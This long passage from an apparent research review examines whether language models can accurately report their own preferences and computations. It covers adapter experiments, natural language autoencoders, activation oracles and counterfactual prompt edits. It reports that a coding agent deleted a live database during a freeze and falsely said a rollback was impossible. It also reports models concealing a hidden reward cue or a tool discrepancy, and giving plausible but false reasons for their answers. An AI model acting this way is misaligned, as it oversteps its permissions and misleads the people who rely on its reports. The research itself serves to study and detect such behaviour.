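To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers, starting from either end. They recorded the layer at which the model's choices and reports stopped matching the target weights. At step 3,000 this layer was five or six layers earlier, so the information about preferences had moved towards the start of the network.

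This fits their suggestion that the network's mechanisms for putting things into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer supplies it. A preference that appears in a later layer can still influence the choice between A and B, but it appears too late for the network to report it.

The removal experiment compares two versions that also differ in how long they trained. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled which layers could learn the preferences. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and its reports had been poor when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 and froze the rest, the reports became much more accurate, and the correlation for choices was still at least 0.75. Training fewer layers was not enough to improve the reports. When the researchers froze the early layers and trained only later ones,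 the correlation for reports was about zero or negative.

A Gemma-4 adapter that reported accurately also stored its preferences in early layers. Nothing in the training rewarded accurate reports, so it remains unexplained why training would move preferences into earlier layers in Qwen3. In the freezing experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model also scored below zero when its late layers were free to change. To explain the negative scores, Atkinson and colleagues speculate that late layers may hold a second, misleading representation of the preferences, and that the smaller models have only that one.

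### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

If accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, reporting and choosing should depend on the same parts of the adapter. A researcher could then look for grounded reports without knowing whether they are true, or even being able to read them.

To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained pairs of small adapters, each pair for one new character. Both adapters in a pair learned from the same data, but one was added to the frozen version from step 1,000 and the other to the frozen version from step 3,000. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but the reports scored below 0.3 on the early version and above 0.9 on the late one.

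They then turned each adapter up in steps from off to fully on, and estimated how much each component contributed to the resulting change in the model's output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_j^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_j}\bigg|_{\beta_k}.$$

In this formula, $\delta_j$ is what component $j$ adds to the activations, $\beta_k$ is how far the adapter is turned up at step $k$, and $L$ measures how far the model's predictions still are from those with the adapter fully on. They used seven steps. Doing this once for choices and once for reports gives two lists of scores, which they compared by cosine similarity:

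$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{c^{\text{choice}} \cdot c^{\text{report}}}{\lVert c^{\text{choice}} \rVert\,\lVert c^{\text{report}} \rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions, and 0 if the two lists have nothing in common.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Even 0.34 is only a partial overlap. For comparison, the three-component lists (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4) have a similarity of 9/25, or 0.36. In the accurate models, the adapter also mattered most in the same layer, layer 38, for both reports and choices. In the inaccurate models, it mattered most in layer 38 for reports but in layer 49 for choices.

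These scores are estimates, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to restore the same share.

The similarity score cannot yet show whether an individual model's reports are trustworthy. Scores among the accurate reporters had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate model. Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can separate groups of models but not individual models, and that a low score is weak evidence against a report.

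The 32 pairs could also differ in similarity because of some other change between versions, since every accurate reporter was built on the version from step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on the version from step 1,000. One result avoids this problem by using only the version from step 1,000, whose reports were more accurate for some characters than for others. Similarity was higher for those characters, as expected, but the correlation was only 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

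Shared components also do not guarantee an accurate report. A model could use one stored preference for both tasks and still reverse its sign when putting it into words. The small Qwen3 models with negative scores would be a good test of this. If their similarity turned out to be high, that would suggest that their choices and reports have a common source, but not that the reports are accurate.

### Stored knowledge or live observation

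Suppose the model reports that capacity counted heavily against a washing machine. It may have observed this while comparing two machines, or it may have learned during training that Gregor dislikes large machines and be recalling that fact. The summary of *Self-interpretability* calls the second possibility "cached self-knowledge". On that explanation, training separately produces a way of choosing and a stored description of it, and the description would stay the same if the way of choosing changed. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the general problem causal bypassing, where an experimenter's change to a model makes its report of a state accurate without that state causing the report.

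Training a model on a behaviour can teach it to answer questions about that behaviour through a simple association. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with words drawn at random from a list of 50. The model could then name the word its answer to a prompt would start with, although its training had not included that question. If training links a prompt to a word, the word is likely to come up whenever the prompt does, including in a question about the model itself. Limiting the model's output to the 50 words also made the task easier.

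Other work suggests that a single learned change can drive both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that had learned to take risky or safe options and could afterwards say which they preferred. They found that the adapter added nearly the same direction to the activations whatever the text was about. For a model trained to be safe, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages. A general shift towards caution would make a model both choose safe options and call itself safe, without monitoring its own choices.

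Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to models that had learned to write insecure code. Adding a single vector was enough to make a model describe its code as insecure in 87% of answers. The vector for risk was almost unrelated to the one for insecure code, and adding it made the model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers. Training therefore added something specific to each trait, though the unchanged part of the network may still use one general mechanism to put such traits into words.

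One fixed vector is unlikely to hold 500 separate weights for 100 characters, so the preference experiments must involve something more elaborate. The principle may still be the same, with the network storing Gregor's weights in one place and looking them up both to choose and to report. That would explain the shared components that Atkinson and colleagues found, and it would ground the report in the preference that guides the choice. Their evidence counts against a wholly separate description in the accurate models, but it cannot distinguish looking up a shared preference from observing a decision.

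In any case, the prompt makes it hard to establish that the models are observing their own decisions. The model is shown two options and asked how it weighted the attributes "while making your decision", but it is told not to give a decision. It may choose silently before it answers, or it may never choose and instead describe how it generally would. Singh and colleagues note that the experiment concerns stable traits rather than any one computation, and that nothing in it requires a second-order representation.

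They also point out that an outsider can learn the weights by sampling the model's choices. This matters because Song and colleagues' definition of introspection compares a model with an outsider who uses no more computation. Atkinson and colleagues fitted a character's weights to 16 choices, each a single token, and averaged 24 reports for the comparison. The outsider's method therefore used less computation, so the reports would probably not count as introspection under this definition.

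Stored knowledge can still be useful to a lender that uses a model to compare loan applications and wants to know which attributes it generally weighs most. A correct answer would help whatever its source. But stored knowledge is an unreliable guide to decisions that depart from the general pattern. If a user mentions that machine A looks nice and the model picks it for that reason, an explanation based on stored preferences would still cite capacity and spin speed. Morris and Plunkett make a similar point about unfamiliar situations, for which training cannot have stored a description.

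An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the weight of capacity inside the network during one decision, leaving the stored preference intact, and asking the model about that decision. The model would report the changed weight if it observed its choice and the old weight if it relied on memory. Accuracy under normal conditions does not predict the result. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activity of single neurons, and many reports that had been accurate no longer matched that activity once the researchers altered it.

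## Models trained to explain their own internals

Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing its own computation correctly, but researchers can add training that does. For this they need an answer key, a large set of questions about a model's internals whose answers they have established by other means. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues produced one automatically. They used interpretability procedures to answer tens of thousands of questions about a *target* model, then trained an *explainer* to give the same answers. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model. Its loss was

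$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(\mathcal{M},q)\mid q\big)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question, $T(\mathcal{M},q)$ is the answer that the procedure computes for the target $\mathcal{M}$, and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. Unlike the loss on human text, this one depends on the target's own mechanism, so training penalises an explanation that is plausible but false.

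### Three kinds of question

For some questions, the explainer had to say what a feature stands for by describing the texts that activate it. It received the feature's direction at a position in its input that would normally hold a word's vector. The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features that language models have labelled after reading texts that activate them.

Others asked what an intervention would do. For example, Qwen3-8B completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", choosing from a short list that also includes Italy. The researchers run the same prompt with Rome instead of Paris, copy the activations at "Rome" from one block of layers into the Paris run, and record the output. The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the copied activations and their location, and must predict whether and how the output would change. If the output changed to "Italy",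 the explainer learns to reply that the most likely output would change to Italy. If it stayed "France", the correct reply is that nothing would change. The researchers included equal numbers of changed and unchanged outputs, so an explainer could not do well by always giving the same reply.

The remaining questions were about whether a hint had affected the target's answer. The target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. The researchers found the correct reply by removing the hint and running the target again. This method turns the counterfactual test into training data and requires no access to activations.

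### Explaining itself and explaining another model

For interventions and hints, the table gives the share of replies that were entirely correct. The other model was Llama-3.1-8B when the target was Qwen3-8B, and vice versa.

| Question | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intervention | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
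| Effect of an intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, and neither could do the task without training. Untrained Qwen3-8B said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

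Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than two other models did, one of them much larger. A language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for their similarity to the labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35%.

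Some of the labels used to score the explainer were wrong. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed only about 27% to errors by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" but was labeled as responding to technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts. An explainer can evidently learn a general rule from noisy labels and then describe some features more accurately than their labels do.

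The intervention results are weaker evidence of access to internals than they first appear. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without showing it the copied activation, its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the activation. Most of Qwen3-8B's success therefore came from the text of the question and what it had learned about how Qwen3-8B tends to respond to such prompts, rather than from reading the activation.

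### Explanations that follow changing behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model, so an explainer that began as a copy of the target may stop behaving like it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which version such a model describes. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt. All the training answers described the original model and stayed fixed. A second term in the loss kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original's:

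$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e_0 \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $e_0$ is the correct explanation for the original model, $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the original and current models assign to an answer, KL measures how far apart $p_0$ and $p$ are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

The model's behaviour still drifted during training. Suppose the original version answers A with a hint and B without it, while the trained version answers B either way. If the trained version had only learned to imitate its training answers, it would report that removing the hint changes its answer to B. The correct report on its current behaviour would be that removing the hint changes nothing.

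The researchers tested this on exam questions with hints, on moral judgments of Reddit stories that the prompt framed in the first or third person, and on refusals that could depend on the user's stated role. When the correct explanations for the current and original versions differed, the generated explanations matched the current version in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases, respectively.

High accuracy alone would not have shown this, because a model can explain new examples correctly by learning how the original Qwen3-8B usually reacts to hints, much as an outside observer could. That knowledge would become outdated as the model's behaviour drifted. No training answer described the new behaviour, so an explanation that matches it must draw on something else, most likely whatever now produces the behaviour.

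Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original model on correct explanations of the drifted one. This copy explained the drifted model correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the drifted model explained itself correctly in about 88%. In another experiment, they added training on answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", but never trained the model to explain these answers. It explained them correctly 90.5% of the time, while a version that had not learned the answers predicted them only at chance.

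The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured how much this shifted the answer and the explanation. Across layers and tokens, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the second term and 0.20 for the original model. This suggests the explanation uses some of the same activations as the answer. But the explanation also has to state what the model would answer without the hint. For that answer, the researchers found a relationship only when they copied activations in one direction between the two kinds of prompt, and they could not explain why.

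The effect depends on conditions that nobody fully understands. Without the second term in the loss, it reversed, so that the explanations fitted the original model better. It persisted when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on explanations that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the correct explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen3-8B still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In a separate experiment with random errors, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the training answers fitted the model's current behaviour and was gone at 60%. At higher learning rates, however, the effect grew even as the model drifted further from its training answers, so a simple threshold probably doesn't explain it.

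In these experiments a model reports what it would do without the hint. It could work this out by silently going through the question again without using the hint. That gives the report a better basis than a stock explanation, and users could check it by removing the hint themselves. But a model could predict its behaviour this way without being able to explain how it adds two numbers.

### Turning an activation into text and back

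Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that does without an answer key. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two networks that both start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $R$ the reconstructor, training reduces the error

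$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and is rewarded for writing texts from which the reconstructor can closely approximate $h$. To earn this reward, it has to include enough information in the text to tell one activation from another.

The reconstruction error does not penalize unreadable text, and in early runs some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this warm start, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so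 its summaries were inferred from the text alone. Only the reinforcement learning can reward the verbalizer for departing from what a reader would guess.

The verbalizer writes the text without changing the target or asking it anything. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the text as Claude's thoughts in readable form, but the verbalizer is more like a translator working from an intercepted message. The accuracy of its text therefore doesn't show whether the target would give an accurate account if asked. Separating the verbalizer from the target can be useful when the target has learned to leave something out of its replies, because the verbalizer is rewarded for conveying the activation. But the verbalizer is a copy of the target and may keep some of its tendencies.

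### How the researchers checked the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some translations by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break, much as Lindsey had planted concepts. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

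Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another test avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and added the resulting difference in activation at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activation. The edit did not include the new answer, so the text had probably captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

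In a case resembling Claude's addition, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" from the original problem outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

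The researchers also tested whether the two networks were using a private code. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### False claims in the translations

NLA texts often contain false statements. The text about the carrot poem quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Another text, about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same throughout training.

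Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Anthropic therefore advises reading NLA texts for themes and confirming them with other methods. Claims about the input are easier to check than a claim that the model suspects a trick, because readers can compare them with the input itself.

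Later work has found that this kind of training can add errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that training on reconstruction made the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Basing the training signal on distributions of possible activations, instead of the standard single activation, kept the improvement and limited the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with other changes to the method. They also found that performance on some of their tests can improve early in training, then decline if training continues for long.

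Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic problem that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it while describing it wrongly. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "the model is carrying the 1" whenever Claude combined an estimate near 92 with a final 5. The reconstructor could learn which activation goes with this sentence and rebuild it perfectly. Translating the sentence into French would not reveal the mistake, because the French sentence identifies the same activation. The test for a private code can therefore rule out gibberish but not a consistently false description. Edits such as changing "reward" to "penalty" are more informative, since they test whether the behaviour changes in the way the new words imply.

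Even an accurate NLA text describes what one activation contains, not the steps that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model uses. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA text suggested that 491 was already present, but an attribution graph was needed to show how 491 competed with 492.

### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a copy of a model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the option that comes last.

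An oracle can answer a specific question that an NLA text might never address, but the question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording their questions raised or lowered their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When asked to explain an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Training on a single, narrow set of questions probably made such errors more common in these oracles.

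### The shared-format objection

A model may outperform other models at explaining itself only because the explainer and the target arrange their activations the same way. Separately trained networks arrange them differently, so Qwen has to learn Llama's arrangement before it can describe a vector from Llama. A copy of Llama already uses that arrangement, which could give it an advantage without any ability to examine itself.

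The results for features fit this explanation well. Llama-3-8B, a close predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B with very similar activations, described the newer model's features as well as the newer model did, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2. In a harder test, the explainers described whole activations, and Li and colleagues measured how well each description predicted where the activation's direction would appear in other texts. The correlation was 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the mapping between formats raised the larger model's correlation to 0.34.

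The objection is less convincing for hints, where the explainer received only text, so Qwen3-8B's 25-point lead over Llama-3.1-8B cannot come from reading an inserted vector more easily. The objection is also hard to reconcile with a result from Guo and colleagues, who trained a fresh copy to explain the drifted model. The copy did about ten points worse than the drifted model did on itself, even though both started from the same network and so presumably had almost identical formats.

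A model can also have an advantage over other models simply because, if it works through a question again, it will usually reach the same answer, while another model may not. This is privileged access, but it need not involve the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require. They illustrate the difference with computer programs. All programs use the values in their memory, but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values. The distinction matters little to a user who wants to know whether a hint affected the answer, as long as the report is right. It matters more to someone who hopes that training on hints will teach a model to report other things about itself.

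### Tests that can be passed from the text alone

Many tests of these tools check whether they can recover information that is also in the input, such as the topic of a passage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that, for some existing tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what a model can learn by reading the target model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably score well on their tests, and they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that activation-reading tools were no more helpful than the transcript for predicting how a model would respond to a changed input.

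One remedy is to give a second model only the text and count only the tool's improvement over that model's score. This control may be too strict. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that if the second model is a copy of the target, it can recreate the same activations from the same text. Equal scores would then show that the task didn't require the tool, but not that the tool had failed to read the activations.

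Researchers can also choose facts that the text does not reveal. They can change an activation without changing the input, as they did with the reward and the penalty, or they can study a model whose training gave it a hidden motive. This second use makes NLAs a candidate tool for audits. The nonsense questions serve a similar purpose, because only a model that has learned the invented answers can give them.

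### Learning a new stock explanation

Training a model on explanations may teach it how a good explanation sounds. The verbalizers kept using the short paragraphs with bold headings that they had learned from Opus 4.5's summaries. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that NLAs for open models mostly summarise their input and invent many of their quotations. One model's reconstructor could use texts written for another model, though with a loss equivalent to about 20% to 60% of the gains from reinforcement learning. At least part of what these texts convey is therefore not specific to one network.

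The experiments with changing behaviour are the best reply, because the content of the explanations changed with the model's behaviour while their style stayed the same. But this kind of training needs examples whose correct answers vary. Guo and colleagues found that models refuse nearly all clearly harmful requests, whatever role the user claims to have. The correct explanation is therefore almost always that the role made no difference, and a model can learn to repeat that without examining anything.

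Addition would pose the same problem. If Claude adds every pair of two-digit numbers by combining an estimate with a last digit, a developer could train it to say so. The explanation would be true, but it would be as much a stock phrase as "I carried the 1", and it would become false if later training changed the method. Training could reward more than a stock phrase only if the method varied, for instance because researchers disabled either the estimate path or the last-digit path in some of the examples. An answer key for 10,000 examples would also take researchers at least 10,000 hours, because each attribution graph takes an hour or more. For now, large answer keys are practical only for questions that an automatic procedure can answer.

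### Effects on general ability

Barez and colleagues warn that training models to report on their processing could reduce their general ability. Guo and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on explanations together with other data, then tested them. The version trained to explain its reaction to hints scored 85.6% on school mathematics problems, down from 87.3% before the training, and changed little on most other tests. The version trained to explain its refusals scored 82.6% on the mathematics problems, and fell from 54.5% to 47.8% on a test of resistance to common misconceptions. The researchers did not test versions trained only on the other data, so the explanations may not have caused these losses.

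The training can also change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Without the term meant to preserve Qwen3-8B's behaviour, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched those of the original model on only about 54% of questions during training, compared with about 86% with the term.

Developers can avoid both problems by training a separate copy of the model to do the explaining, as with NLAs. This leaves the deployed model unchanged, so it will answer "How did you get that?" as it did before.

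## Explanations given to users of everyday answers

A user who asks an assistant why it did something usually has only its reply to go on, and may have to act on it at once. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked in response to empty queries. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work.

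The agent was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed all versions of the database, but that the rollback worked. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, so accounts differ on how he got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. According to NDTV, he also said the tool had backups that users could restore with one click.

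The claim about panic is much harder to check. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin's question to the agent began, "So you deleted our entire database without permission". A person asked that might well say they had panicked, so a model could write the same thing whatever had happened in its network. But researchers could test whether the empty queries contributed to the deletion. They would put copies of the agent in the same situation many times, with empty results in half the runs and normal results in the other half, and compare the number of deletions.

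### Changing the factor that an account names

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme ran counterfactual tests of this kind on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained the function

$$\mathrm{randomNum}(\mathit{max}, \mathit{min}) = \lfloor u \cdot \mathit{max} \rfloor + \mathit{min}, \qquad 0 \le u < 1,$$

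where $u$ is a random number and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the first term runs from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said it lay between 2 and 9.

Suppose Gemma explained that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. To test this, one renames them "a" and "b", leaves everything else alone, and samples many replies to both versions. The researchers sampled 30 of each. The error appeared in 26 replies with the original names and in one with the new names:

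$$\frac{26}{30} - \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.83, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{30} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{30}} \approx 0.07.$$

A difference of 83 percentage points with a standard error of 7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. A single reply to each version would be much weaker evidence, because models generate text partly at random. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the two replies will still differ in that behaviour half the time.

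Further edits narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment that explains both inputs | 73% |
| A request to find bugs | 43% |

The error depends mainly on the two names occurring together, so an account that attributed it to the surrounding script would be false. The last row is harder to interpret. The model that ran the experiments rejected the idea that Gemma had avoided pointing out a bug in order to be helpful, because the error often remained when the user asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, which could have happened because it removed a reluctance or because it made Gemma read more carefully. The test shows that changing the prompt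 affects the error rate, but not why, or how the network gets from the two names to the wrong range.

### Experiments on real conversations

The researchers took most of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and added about 9% that involved tools or special instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 replies to each prompt and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them. It then looked for the cause by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times for each behaviour. After every edit, another model used a fixed yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurred. Each investigation cost about one to two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

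The researchers used the results to write claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible, since Opus had picked those edits as worth trying. The researchers removed claims about vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect did not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

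This method can expose a false reason even when the model gives it before answering. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in all 30 replies and explained in its written working that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only four. Like the shoppers choosing stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study, the model gave a sensible reason and did not mention position.

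The study does not give an overall accuracy rate for models' explanations, because the researchers used only the measured effects of edits as ground truth. They did test whether a model's explanation helped five other models judge the claims. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help them any more than the conversation alone did.

They also asked the two models to explain why they gave answers that agreed with a hint, which was either the user's opinion on a moral question or a cue in an exam question. The hint had caused half of these answers, and the model would have given the other half without it. The table shows how often the explanations named the hint.

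| Model | Opinion: caused the answer | Opinion: made little difference | Exam cue: caused the answer | Exam cue: made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Without training, the models' explanations almost never acknowledged that a user's opinion had influenced the answer. After training on explanations from the investigations, the smaller model cited the hint about equally often whether or not it had affected the answer, so it had only learned a new stock explanation. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent. On the real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were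 often wrong.

Training on a narrower question worked better. The researchers showed each model one of its own conversations and one claim, and trained it to say whether the claim was true. Qwen3.5-397B learned from investigations it had carried out itself, so its improvement cannot have come from a stronger model's knowledge. The training also improved the models' answers in the hint experiments, although it included no examples from them. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that removing a hint would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B nearly always said before training that removing a hint would not change its answer, and training only partly corrected this. Afterwards, it recognised only 11% of the cases where an opinion had mattered.

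On new conversations, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the transcript. Activation-reading tools did not help Opus, perhaps partly because their output rarely identifies a cause. The text from a natural language autoencoder almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other for only three of 479 true claims.

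### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then trained both on claims about Llama. The two models were equally good at predicting Qwen's behaviour, and also Llama's, so neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained models to predict, without writing any working, a simple property of their own answer, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama in 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o was right about itself in 49.4% of cases, and Llama was right about GPT-4o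 in 36.6%. After the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%.

*Would this change your answer?* cites Binder and colleagues for a negative result, which is correct for one of their experiments but not for the study as a whole. In that experiment, they trained models to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior.

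Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by producing the answer internally and then identifying the property in question. This would explain why their models could not predict the length of a reply or the main character of a story, since a model cannot produce a long text in a single forward pass. A model would have to produce two long replies internally and compare them to predict how an edit will change a reply of several paragraphs, so it is unsurprising that the models had no advantage on real conversations. It is less clear why Llama had no advantage with "Are you sure?".

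Answer length may also help explain a conflict with Li and colleagues, who used the same two small models and found that Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of a hint much better than Llama did. Guo and colleagues, whose trained models followed changes in their own behaviour, used hint questions that a model answers with a single token, while models in the August 2026 study wrote free-form replies. The researchers in that study are unsure what explains the difference, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that with such varied behaviour a model needs more examples before any private information becomes detectable.

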